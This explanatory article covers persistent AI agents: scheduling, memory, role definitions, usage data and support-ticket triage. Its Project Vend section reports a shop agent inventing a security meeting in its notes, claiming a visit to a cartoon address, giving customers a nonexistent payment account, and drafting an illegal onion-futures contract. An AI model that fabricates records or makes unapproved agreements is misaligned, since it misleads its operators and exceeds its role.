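# Delegating recurring tasks to persistent AI agents: ticket triage, forum monitoring and news tracking

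## What is a persistent AI agent, and how does it carry out a recurring task?

A persistent AI agent is software that uses a language model to do the same job repeatedly and keeps information from each run for the next. Companies and private users give these agents recurring tasks such as sorting support tickets, watching a forum for posts that need an answer, and summarizing the morning's news. The software spread in 2026, first as open-source programs that enthusiasts ran on their own machines and later as products from OpenAI, Meta and other large companies.

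### Model, tools and memory

The language model at the centre of an agent is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window, and it retains nothing after producing an answer. Most of an agent's other software exists because of these two limits. For Tuesday's news summary to leave out what Monday's covered, another program must store Monday's summary and place it in the context window on Tuesday. Information returned to the context window in this way is the agent's memory.

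A tool is a function that the model can call through the surrounding software, for example to search the web, write a file or send a message. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the context window. The model then continues, often with another request. An agent is a language model with tools that let it act. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the agent, gives it its job and is responsible for it.

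A run is one execution of a recurring job, from its start to its final output or action. Each run is started by a trigger, which can be a clock time, an interval or an event such as the arrival of a ticket. A heartbeat is a periodic trigger that makes the agent check whether anything needs doing. At every run, the model receives its standing instructions, which are the written role, rules and limits for the job.

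### Scripts, chatbots and persistent agents

Programmers have automated recurring work for decades with scheduled scripts. On Unix systems, the usual scheduler is cron, which runs a program at set times, and the program follows the same fixed logic every time. Agent software still uses scripts for some jobs. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own devices and talk to through messaging apps. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* describes several job types, including one that runs a shell command on a schedule without calling a model. Its example checks the length of a queue every fifteen minutes and posts the result to a Telegram chat. Using a model for this job would only add cost. But a script cannot identify a ticket from a customer who is about to leave unless someone has worked out in advance what such a ticket looks like.

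A chatbot can make that kind of judgement, but only when someone asks it to. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Tencent and several universities, describes how AI systems developed from chatbots into persistent agents. Chatbots gave quick answers from what the model had learned in training. Early agents could call tools, but a badly formatted request or a failed call could derail the whole task. The newest systems work in a persistent workspace, where files, logs, permissions and reusable procedures stay in place after a task ends. The survey calls this latest stage the "OpenClaw Era". In practice the stages overlap (OpenClaw itself runs plain scripts, ordinary chats and persistent jobs side by side), but the survey is right that the change lies in what remains after a task.

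*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines an agent as always-on if its policy at time *t*, meaning how it chooses its next action, depends on state accumulated before *t*, beyond the current prompt or task. In marketing, the term suggests that the model works around the clock, but under this definition an agent that runs for one minute each morning qualifies if yesterday's notes affect what it does today. Running continuously isn't enough if the program erases everything between requests.

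They turn this into three conditions that one can check against a real system:

- The agent has an identity that survives restarts, so that the same agent is recoverable after an interruption and somebody can hold it to account for what it did before.
- It maintains durable state of its own, which it can change and which outlasts the interaction that produced it.
- It can use that state in later actions. Notes that nothing ever reads back do not count.

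State here includes memory in the everyday sense, along with lists of open tasks, access credentials, permissions and trigger conditions, because each can shape or authorise a later action. Ding and colleagues add that when an agent's state has consequences, it should be possible to reconstruct what the agent had on record, when, and why it acted. They treat this as an obligation rather than part of the definition, because many current systems would fail it.

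The definition is wide enough to include a chatbot that saves facts about its user. It excludes a model that answers questions about a long document or searches a fixed collection that it never writes to. A prompt sent at seven every morning to a model that starts blank and saves nothing is harder to classify. Ding and colleagues count stored triggers as state, and they list a calendar agent among the systems that qualify. But the state has to belong to the agent and be open to change, and a timer that only the operator can change seems closer to a traditional script whose last step calls a language model. OpenClaw can run a daily briefing either way, so an operator who wants to know which kind they have must check what carries over between runs.

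### One run of a morning digest

Suppose a small housing charity sets up OpenClaw to produce a short digest of rental law news at seven each morning.

A scheduler outside the model starts the run. OpenClaw's *Automations* describes a scheduler that stores jobs, starts the agent at the right time and can send the output to a chat channel or another program, or not send it at all. An older page, OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, says the scheduler runs in the Gateway, OpenClaw's background program, and keeps its jobs on disk so that a restart does not erase them. At the charity, the scheduler therefore runs all night, while the model does nothing until seven. The same software could instead start a run when an e-mail arrives in a Gmail inbox.

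The software then fills the context window. OpenClaw keeps most of what it needs for this in a folder of plain text files, which the operator can edit. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, including how the agent should use its memory, SOUL.md sets persona, tone and boundaries, and USER.md holds the user's stable preferences. The software loads all three at the start of every session unless the operator chooses a lighter setup. The charity's AGENTS.md might require the digest to link to the original court ruling or statute wherever one exists. The software also adds the prompt for this particular job to the context window.

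By default, OpenClaw truncates any general file longer than 20,000 characters and allows 60,000 characters for all of them together, so a rule in an overlong file may never reach the model. If a required file is missing, OpenClaw inserts a missing-file marker and continues the run.

Next the agent reads its sources. The model requests a search or a web page, the software fetches it and adds the text to the context window, and the cycle repeats until the model has enough information for the task. A script is better suited to some of this work. In *Automate Anything with Cron*, Nous Research, which develops a similar agent called Hermes, recommends using a small script to fetch a web page and compare it with the previous version. The model receives only the result and judges whether the change is important. This makes the comparison exact and avoids filling the model's limited context window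 with pages that have not changed.

The model then picks the five articles, out of perhaps forty, that matter to tenants in the charity's area, and drops the ones it covered yesterday. This selection is the reason the charity wanted a model. The model bases it only on its instructions, its notes and the articles. The scheduler records whether the run finished or failed, but not whether the model picked the right articles.

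OpenClaw's developers specify that in an unattended run in its own session, the final reply must be the finished product rather than a plan, an acknowledgement or a question, because no user is there to respond. When there is nothing to report, the model returns the code NO_REPLY and the software sends no message. The charity's staff therefore can't tell from an empty chat whether there was no relevant news or the model overlooked something.

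Last, the agent writes down what the next run will need. In OpenClaw, it can keep these notes in a dated log file for each day. A separate file, MEMORY.md, holds a shorter selection of lasting facts and decisions. A job can also have a "scratch", a private note that the software includes in the context of each of the job's runs and that the agent can update as it works. The charity's agent might list there the rulings it has already reported. Without such a record, Thursday's digest may well repeat Wednesday's.

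### The heartbeat

The digest is a specific task that runs at a set time, but OpenClaw also became known for a looser arrangement, in which the agent started up at intervals and looked for something to do. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documents the design as it stood in mid-2026. Every thirty minutes by default (every hour with some Anthropic logins), the software sent the model a fixed prompt telling it to read HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention. The file was a short checklist, and the developers' sample starts with a quick scan of the inboxes for anything urgent. If the reply opened or closed with HEARTBEAT_OK and contained no more than 300 other characters, the software discarded it without showing it to the user.

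At half-hour intervals, the agent runs 48 times a day. Most of these runs would presumably end without a message, but each one requires a call to the model. OpenClaw therefore skipped the run when the checklist file was empty. If the file was missing, the run went ahead and the model had to choose what to do without a checklist. Deleting the file would have made the checks less predictable instead of stopping them.

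Between early September and late November 2026, the developers retired this mechanism. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains how existing heartbeats become ordinary scheduled jobs, each with its own schedule, prompt, scratch and run history. Setup now creates one such job, named "Proactive check", which still runs every thirty minutes by default. The heartbeat idea therefore survives as a recurring task with an unusually open instruction. Unlike the old heartbeat, the new jobs do not suppress duplicate messages, so the same update can reach the user more than once, and avoiding repeats depends more on the notes in the job's scratch.

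### Fresh and shared sessions

An operator also has to choose how much earlier conversation each run can see. A session is a continuous exchange with its own transcript. A run in a fresh session begins with a new transcript, while a run in a shared session joins a conversation that already exists, and the model sees what came before. OpenClaw offers four settings:

| Session | What the run sees of earlier conversation | Suggested use |
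| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated | None; each run starts a new transcript | Reports and background chores |
| Main | The agent's ongoing main conversation | Reminders and system events |
| Current | A limited recent part of the conversation in which the user created the job | Recurring work that depends on that conversation |
| Custom | A named session that grows from run to run | Work that builds on its own history, such as a daily team update |

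Suppose someone at the charity tells the agent in chat on Wednesday to stop including commercial leases. In a shared session, Thursday's digest leaves them out because the remark is part of the transcript. In a fresh session, the agent doesn't see the remark, so commercial leases return on Thursday unless someone has added the change to the instructions or the agent's memory. Nous Research warns users that scheduled jobs in Hermes start with no memory of the current chat, so the prompt must contain everything the agent needs. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes an alternative, a command that repeats an instruction inside the same conversation whenever that conversation is idle.

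When runs share a session, the transcript grows, the model has to process it again at each run, and old tasks can resurface. OpenClaw's heartbeat ran in the main session by default, and its standard prompt included an instruction not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", which suggests that the developers had seen the model do so. They also offered the option of running each heartbeat in a fresh session to cut the cost sharply. When a transcript outgrows the context window, the software has to replace part of it with a summary. This is called compaction, and it can lose details.

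A fresh session still loads the instruction files and the job's scratch files, so an agent that starts a new transcript every morning can be fully persistent in Ding and colleagues' sense. However, OpenClaw's developers want MEMORY.md to load only in the main, private session, to keep personal facts out of group chats, so a fact stored there may not reach a digest that runs in its own session. For a report that should come out the same way every day, a fresh session with good notes seems like the better default, because whatever carries over is in files the operator can read.

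### How the products arrived

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which worked through tasks on a virtual computer. One sample request in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) was to look at the user's calendar and brief them on upcoming client meetings in light of recent news. In that example, the user had to ask for the briefing.

OpenClaw began that autumn as Warelay, Peter Steinberger's tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, traced its names through the project's version history, starting with the first version on 24 November 2025. By 19 December it was billed as a personal AI assistant, and on 30 January 2026, after several more name changes, it became OpenClaw. By mid-February it had around 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code. Steinberger then announced that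 he was joining OpenAI and would hand the project to an independent foundation. Imitators soon followed, and Willison saw "Claw" becoming the general word for agents that run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging apps and can schedule tasks.

Scheduling was the feature established companies were missing. On 25 February 2026 Willison said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had no documented way to run tasks on a schedule. Willison had to add a correction because Anthropic had just announced recurring tasks for Cowork, its more general agent. Those tasks ran only while the user's computer was awake and the Claude app was open. If the computer was asleep at seven, Cowork produced the digest once it woke up.

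OpenAI next launched ChatGPT Work, on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes it as an agent that acts across a user's apps and files and can work on a project for hours. It also schedules its own tasks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. In September, Meta's personal agent, Muse, reached a mass audience. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower of about 2.8 million downloads in Muse's first two weeks, and lists Microsoft's Autopilot and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot among its competitors.

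OpenAI responded with Dots on 29 September 2026. Each Dot has its own computer in OpenAI's cloud, so it can keep working while the user's laptop is asleep, and it can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI says a Dot carries context from one channel to another, so a user can start a project in ChatGPT and continue it in Slack, the workplace chat service. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) reports that Dots launched for subscribers of two of the paid ChatGPT plans, with business-wide versions to follow once an administrator switches them on. These descriptions come from OpenAI, and the Dots stumbled a few times in its live demonstration.

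When a Dot has no assigned task, it looks through the connected apps for things that may need doing, which OpenAI calls proactive research. During this research it can read but not send or change anything. This resembles OpenClaw's heartbeat, but with a firmer limit on the actions that can follow. One example use in TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* is a morning report based on the user's calendar. OpenAI had suggested much the same job for ChatGPT agent fourteen months earlier, but the Dot can now start it without a request.

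## What jobs do people give these agents, and how do they define the role?

The most detailed figures on what agents do come from the companies that sell the models, because the requests pass through their servers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API, the interface that lets outside software use its Claude models. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which calls belong to the same agent, so the researchers studied each call separately, together with the instructions and conversation around it.

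Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that an error would have no consequences, and a 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. Autonomy scores were low for agents that appeared to follow explicit human instructions and high for agents that appeared to work independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

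Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few percent. But several standing jobs were among the groups with the highest autonomy, and their risk scores were low:

| What the agent was doing | Autonomy | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking system health during a heartbeat | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
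| Monitoring email and alerting operators to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records on request | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Only 0.8% of all calls appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions rather than as precise measurements. A risk of 2.2 seems low for an agent that trades real money, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the trades were real or part of a test. The sample counts calls rather than agents, so a programming agent that edits files 200 times weighs as much as twenty digest agents that make ten searches each. The software share therefore reflects the volume of activity better than the number of jobs. The data cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, before most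 of the always-on products existed.

A bigger problem for standing jobs is that a score for one call doesn't measure the combined effect of a month of runs. An agent that makes 30 calls in each daily run makes 900 in a month, and at a rate of 0.8% about seven of those would be irreversible. The rate varies between agents. A read-only digest makes no irreversible calls, while an agent that answers customers by email makes one with every reply. Low-risk calls can also do harm through repetition. One failed email check does little harm, but if the agent overlooks the same supplier's invoices every day for a month, the supplier may stop delivering.

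### What later data add

Office work is more prominent in the figures for Cowork. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) covers 1.2 million sessions from three weeks in May 2026. Business process and operations, which includes pulling scattered updates into one report, made up 33.4% of sessions. Software development made up 8.7%, research and intelligence 6.4%, and customer support only 0.8%. The support figure may be low because a company that automates its ticket queue would probably connect a model to its helpdesk software instead of using Cowork. The categories don't record what started the work, so a scheduled weekly report counts the same as one that somebody asked for.

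Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) shows that requests for news in Claude's chat and Cowork products peak at 7 a.m. local time. A scheduler could make the same request for someone who asks for the news every morning. The report also shows that how much people delegate depends strongly on the product. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt.

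許's *AI代理全面接管工作* cites OpenAI figures on Codex, the company's programming agent. In May 2026, 80.6% of sampled users made at least one request that would have taken a person half an hour or more, and 25.6% made at least one that would have taken eight hours or more. Long tasks like these aren't necessarily recurring.

About 15% of the 501 business leaders surveyed by the consulting firm Deloitte reported coordinated, large-scale use of several agents. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that companies were expanding their use of agents mainly in repetitive, low-risk work such as customer support and IT.

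Ramp Economics Lab, the research group of the corporate-card company Ramp, looked for autonomous agents in business data. Its economists Ara Kharazian and Ryan Stevens reasoned that such agents would keep working at weekends, so the weekend share of AI use would rise as they spread. The weekend share fell instead. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use (tokens are the units of text by which providers meter their models) went from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of ordinary card transactions. Kharazian and Stevens concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

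This is decent evidence that autonomous agents do not yet account for much of what businesses spend on AI. It is weaker evidence about the number of standing jobs, because a support agent has less to do on Sunday if customers write less then, an operator may schedule a digest only for weekdays, and a short morning summary uses far fewer tokens than an afternoon of programming.

### From watching to acting

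Operators' descriptions of their own agents include details that usage figures lack, especially how much an agent may do before a person checks the result. The agents with the least responsibility only watch and report. A 2026 tutorial on freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, sets up three agents that run at eight each morning and write short notes on Alphabet's share price, AI news and the weather. Karma Patel's *Running Autonomous AI Agents 24/7* describes a larger system, with morning briefings, market scanners and health checks that post to Slack. OpenClaw's built-in email trigger also summarizes new mail for the user and never replies to it, according to *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), which compares OpenClaw with another personal assistant.

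An agent that only reports can't send a customer a wrong answer, but its operator may stop reading the sources and then depend on what the agent selects. Claude Duet, an always-on agent that Anthropic opened to a first group of users in October 2026, watches the user's apps, sends a daily brief and flags items that need attention. Anthropic warns that Duet can misjudge urgency or misread context, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*.

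Sorting gives the agent more influence, because its labels determine what people look at first. One example in OpenAI's announcement of workspace agents, which teams set up in ChatGPT and can run on a schedule, is the Product Feedback Router. This single agent monitors Slack, support channels and public forums, turns the feedback into prioritized tickets and writes a weekly summary. If it gives a serious complaint a low priority, people may not get to that complaint for some time.

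When an agent drafts, a person still decides what goes out. OpenAI's sales team uses an agent that researches potential customers and leaves follow-up emails as drafts in a salesperson's inbox. Its accounting team has one that prepares parts of the month-end close and attaches the inputs and control totals that a reviewer needs. Without these, checking a draft can take as long as writing it. At the software company Rippling, a sales consultant built an agent that researches accounts, summarizes calls and posts the results to Slack. In a testimonial on OpenAI's page, Rippling's Ankur Bhatt says this work used to take sales staff five to six hours a week, but he gives no measurement of how good the summaries are.

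When an agent replies to people directly, no one reviews its text before they read it. OpenAI's product team uses an agent in Slack that answers employees' questions, links to documentation and can file a ticket when it finds a new issue. At ServiceNow, which sells this kind of software, agents handle requests to the internal service desk. Kellie Romack, ServiceNow's chief digital information officer, said in a talk that 85% of the service-desk staff had moved to higher-level jobs (TechTarget, *MIT EmTech*, 2026). The rest manage the agents and resolve the cases that the agents can't.

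The agents with the most discretion act on records, accounts or money. OpenAI's Software Reviewer checks employees' software requests against company policy and files IT tickets when needed. Duet can buy things with a virtual card. It is designed to ask permission before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything, and some actions, such as trading securities, stay restricted even if the user approves.

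Few real jobs fit just one of these levels. OpenAI's Lead Outreach Agent scores potential customers, drafts emails to them and updates the customer database, so it sorts, drafts and acts in the same run. An operator therefore has to decide how much discretion to give the agent for each action. OpenAI's settings let an operator require approval for sensitive steps such as sending an email or editing a spreadsheet.

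### What a role definition contains

An employee who gets a vague assignment can ask a colleague what it means. An agent that starts at seven in the morning with nobody online has only its standing instructions and whatever notes it kept. These need to cover:

- the purpose of the job, so that the model has something to go by when no rule fits
- the sources it should read
- the criteria for what matters
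- the actions it may take
- when it should stay silent
- when it should ask a person, and whom
- when the job ends

The news agent in the freeCodeCamp tutorial shows how easily an operator can miss one of these. Its instructions are to turn search results into three to five bullet points, each on one important story with a link. They don't define "important" or allow for a day without important news, so on such a day the model will presumably promote minor stories to fill the quota. The agents also don't read back any record from the scheduler, so the news agent isn't persistent by Ding and colleagues' definition.

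Suppose the housing charity with the morning digest also runs a public forum for tenants, and wants an agent to check it every hour. A usable role might read:

> Help the advice team find forum posts that need an answer from staff. Your sources are the new posts and replies on the "Evictions" and "Repairs" boards since the last run, and the charity's published guides. Do not open links to other sites. Report a post if the writer mentions a court date, an order to leave or a lockout within the next 14 days; if a question has had no reply for 24 hours; or if a reply contradicts a guide. You may only read the boards and guides, write to the staff channel, and update the run log and the list of reported posts. Never post on the forum or message its members. If nothing qualifies, send no message, but record the time and the number of posts read in the log. Do not report a post again unless something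 has changed. If you are unsure whether a post qualifies, report it, mark it "unsure" and give the reason. If a board will not load, tell the duty adviser. Stop on 31 March unless the duty adviser renews the job.

The log entry lets staff tell whether the forum is quiet or the agent is broken. The "unsure" label is for posts that the criteria don't cover, such as one from a tenant whose landlord is "being weird about the keys".

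A busy manager might instead type, "Keep an eye on our forum, help people where you can, and tell us about anything important." One morning there are two new threads. The first is an argument about rent strikes with sixty replies. In the second, titled "Quick question" and with no replies, a tenant asks whether they really have to be out by Friday. The model could reasonably take "important" to mean the busy thread and report only that. Under the longer role description, the Friday deadline clearly counts as something to report.

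"Help people where you can" is a worse instruction. If the agent's forum account can post, the model may treat this as permission to reply to the tenant directly in the charity's name, and someone could lose their home if it gets the deadline wrong. The instruction also has no rule for when to stay silent, so staff may get a message every hour, most of them trivial, until they mute the channel. It has no end date either, so the job carries on after the manager who set it up has left. A strong model would probably avoid some of these errors by guessing what the charity wants, but it has to guess again at every run and may guess differently.

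Users' accounts suggest that these boundaries matter a great deal in practice. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had used OpenClaw or tried to. A language model labelled each post by the human value it concerned, the part of the agent involved and whether the agent met or undermined that value. The users' values clustered around the conditions they had set for a run, such as what it cost, what the agent could reach, what it recorded and when it had to ask. The agent met the value at stake in 67.7% of posts about how well it did its task, 34.7% of posts about the burden on money and other resources, and 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk. Some of that gap is to be expected, because people rarely post on Reddit to report that no data leaked. Still, the charity's role above doesn't cover cost, and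 an operator who pays for every run should probably add a spending limit.

Writing everything down also has a limit, because the operator's rules are only part of what the model reads at each run. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on Mac computers, documents an OpenClaw prompt of 675 lines and more than 33,000 characters. About 414 lines came from seven workspace files, including the ones for identity, tools and the heartbeat. A role also grows after the operator writes it. Patel's system has saved about 40 corrections and applies them in every later session. Patel says it never repeats a mistake but offers no test of this.

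### Project Vend: a shopkeeper with a broad role

In the best-documented case of a broad role, an agent ran a small shop. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers roughly the first month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, kept notes and talked to customers over Slack. Andon Labs staff did the physical work for an hourly fee and secretly acted as its wholesaler.

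The published part of the role made Claudius the owner of a vending machine, with instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It also included practical details, such as how many products fit in a slot, and an instruction to be concise. The excerpt has no minimum margin, no rule on discounts and no step for checking costs before quoting a price, so Claudius had wide freedom over how to make a profit.

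Claudius did some of the work well, finding suppliers for unusual requests and refusing orders for harmful items, but it lost money. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others asked for metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost. The sharpest fall in the shop's value came from buying cubes that Claudius then sold at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

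Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. One employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with a nonexistent woman at Andon Labs, then claimed to have visited the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, to sign a contract. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded an invented meeting with security, at which it supposedly learned that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. It then went back to running the shop. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. One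 month in one shop is too little to show how common such episodes are, but an operator who read only the sales figures would have missed this one.

Later in 2025 the partners changed most of the setup, and Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes the results. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It got a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It could create payment links to collect money before placing an order. It still could not pay for purchases itself, so a person checked each one. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

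The partners also divided the duties among three agents. Clothius took over custom T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, while Claudius kept to food and drink. This worked, and many of the custom products made a decent profit. The third agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After Cash started, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. On some nights Cash and Claudius exchanged messages until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Cash. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, so they usually found the same requests reasonable.

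One of the changes that helped most was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a customer who asked for a new product. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic. It is hard to say how much of the recovery this explains, because the models, tools and prompts all changed over the same months, and the staff had begun to tire of haggling. Still, the procedure is easy to copy, and it addresses the step where the cube sales went wrong.

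The new arrangement worked much less well against people trying to trick it. Anthropic gave a copy of the shop to reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, who found creative ways to get things for free. There seems to have been no third phase. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business*, a survey from April 2026, covers the two phases and then a separate experiment about a marketplace.

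Even friendly customers could lead the agents outside their role. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Another employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash had drafted terms for 400 pounds before a colleague mentioned that a 1958 US law bans this kind of contract. An operator is unlikely to think of writing a rule about onion futures, but a rule that a person must approve any new kind of agreement would have covered both cases.

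## How well do agents sort and answer support tickets?

A support ticket is a customer's request for help, which a company tracks until someone closes it. Handling one takes several steps, and an agent can be good at some and poor at others. Suppose a bank customer writes, under the subject line "Card question", that she doesn't recognize three payments from last night.

| Step | A possible mistake | What it costs |
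| --- | --- | --- |
| Classify | The agent labels the ticket a general question, not fraud | Every later step starts from the wrong label |
| Set urgency | The ticket joins the routine queue | The thief keeps spending |
| Route | The ticket goes to the team that orders new cards | Hours pass while teams forward it |
| Find the policy | The agent picks the rules for quarrels with a shop, not for stolen cards | The answer contains the wrong deadline |
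| Draft | The draft doesn't tell her to block the card | A reviewer's time, or more if the reviewer overlooks it |
| Reply | The agent promises a refund that the bank doesn't offer | She relies on it, and the bank may have to pay |
| Act on the account | The agent cancels the wrong card | She can't pay for anything, and the stolen card still works |

Sending a ticket to the wrong group mostly causes delay, and people do it too. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a review of research on sorting tickets, bug reports and alerts, notes that staff sometimes transfer a ticket to a group that can't solve it, which can start a long chain of transfers. But each group in the chain at least opens the ticket. If an agent marks a fraud report as routine, nobody may open it for two days. Urgency ratings therefore need a stricter test than the other sorting steps.

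### Precision, recall and the missed ticket

According to the same review, triage studies define their tasks and measure their results so differently that they are rarely comparable. The measures that matter most to an operator are precision, the share of tickets flagged as urgent that are urgent, and recall, the share of urgent tickets that the agent finds.

Suppose 1,000 tickets arrive each day and 20 of them are urgent. The agent finds 95% of the urgent ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

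- Real alarms: 95% of 20 = 19
- False alarms: 5% of 980 = 49
- All alarms: 19 + 49 = 68
- Recall: 19 / 20 = 95%
- Precision: 19 / 68 = 28%

Although the agent rarely misjudges a ticket, nearly three out of four of its alarms are false because only 2% of tickets are urgent. Accuracy, the share of all tickets judged correctly, is a poor measure of this problem, since an agent that never flagged anything would score 98%, higher than this agent's 95%.

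Staff now read 68 tickets a day closely instead of 1,000, but the agent still misses one urgent ticket a day. If the operator told the agent to be more selective, it might wrongly flag only 1% of ordinary tickets but find only 80% of the urgent ones. Staff would then get about 26 flagged tickets a day, 16 of them urgent, and miss four urgent tickets. A bank that handles fraud reports should clearly prefer the 68 flagged tickets, but a shop where "urgent" means a late parcel might prefer the 26.

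*TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that picks out serious tickets, such as those about outages or complaints, at the cloud service of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and alerts the team responsible. It checks a ticket again whenever the conversation continues, since important details often come out only then. Between August and December 2024 it processed 20,066 tickets and escalated 2,012. Staff rated 472 of these escalations, and about 81% of the ratings were favourable. On 160 rated tickets from the last two months, the best version had a precision of 81.8% and a recall of 91.2%.

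The precision figure seems fairly solid, although staff rated fewer than a quarter of the alerts. The recall figure is much weaker because TickIt had already escalated all 160 test tickets, so the test excluded any urgent tickets it had missed. The 91.2% is the share of known good alarms that the best version would have raised again, and the study can't show how many of the other 18,054 tickets were urgent. Assuming the staff ratings hold for all the alerts, TickIt's recall was about 90% if 1% of the unflagged tickets were urgent and about 64% if 5% were.

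Liu and colleagues also ran one prompt on five models. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had the highest precision, at 91.6%, but a recall of only 35.2%. Staff who judged it by its alerts alone would have thought it excellent, because most of the alerts were correct and they would not have seen the nearly two-thirds of cases it missed.

To measure recall, someone has to read a random sample of the tickets the agent did not flag, and the sample can't be tiny. In the example above, the agent misses one ticket among the 932 it leaves unflagged each day, so a person who reads 100 of those a day will find a missed ticket about one day in nine. After a month they would have found around three, enough for a rough estimate.

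### What happened when an agent answered shoppers

Measuring how well an agent answers customers is harder than counting its sorting errors. The best field evidence comes from a randomized experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an agent that handled simple, standardized chats and to handle all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without the agent.

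Only 5.8% of the chats were simple enough for the agent. Their average duration fell by 16.8%, and the share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days did not change significantly. Their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The supervised workers' other chats became slightly faster and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers had more attention for them. Across all chats, service was 3.2% faster with no clear change in quality.

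The agent completed 35% of its 11,069 chats alone. In the rest a worker took over, either because monitoring software detected a problem or because the worker decided to step in. Wang and colleagues compared each group with similar chats that people had handled from start to finish:

| How the chat went | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
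| Software detected an issue beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| A worker stepped in before the software did | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

These comparisons are less reliable than the main experiment because chats were not randomly assigned to the four groups, but the differences are large. Handing over a technical problem took longer but did not reduce quality. Handovers of angry customers usually came too late to help.

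The first row is the most relevant to running support without people. Customers who dealt only with the agent finished in about a third of the time and came back no more often, yet rated the service almost a full point lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the agent's communication style. That may be right, but only 17% of all chats received a rating. Customers who give up don't come back either, so the return rate doesn't prove that their problems were solved. The experiment used a model from 2024. A current one would probably finish more of these chats alone, though it's unclear whether customers would like it any better.

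### Customer-service benchmarks

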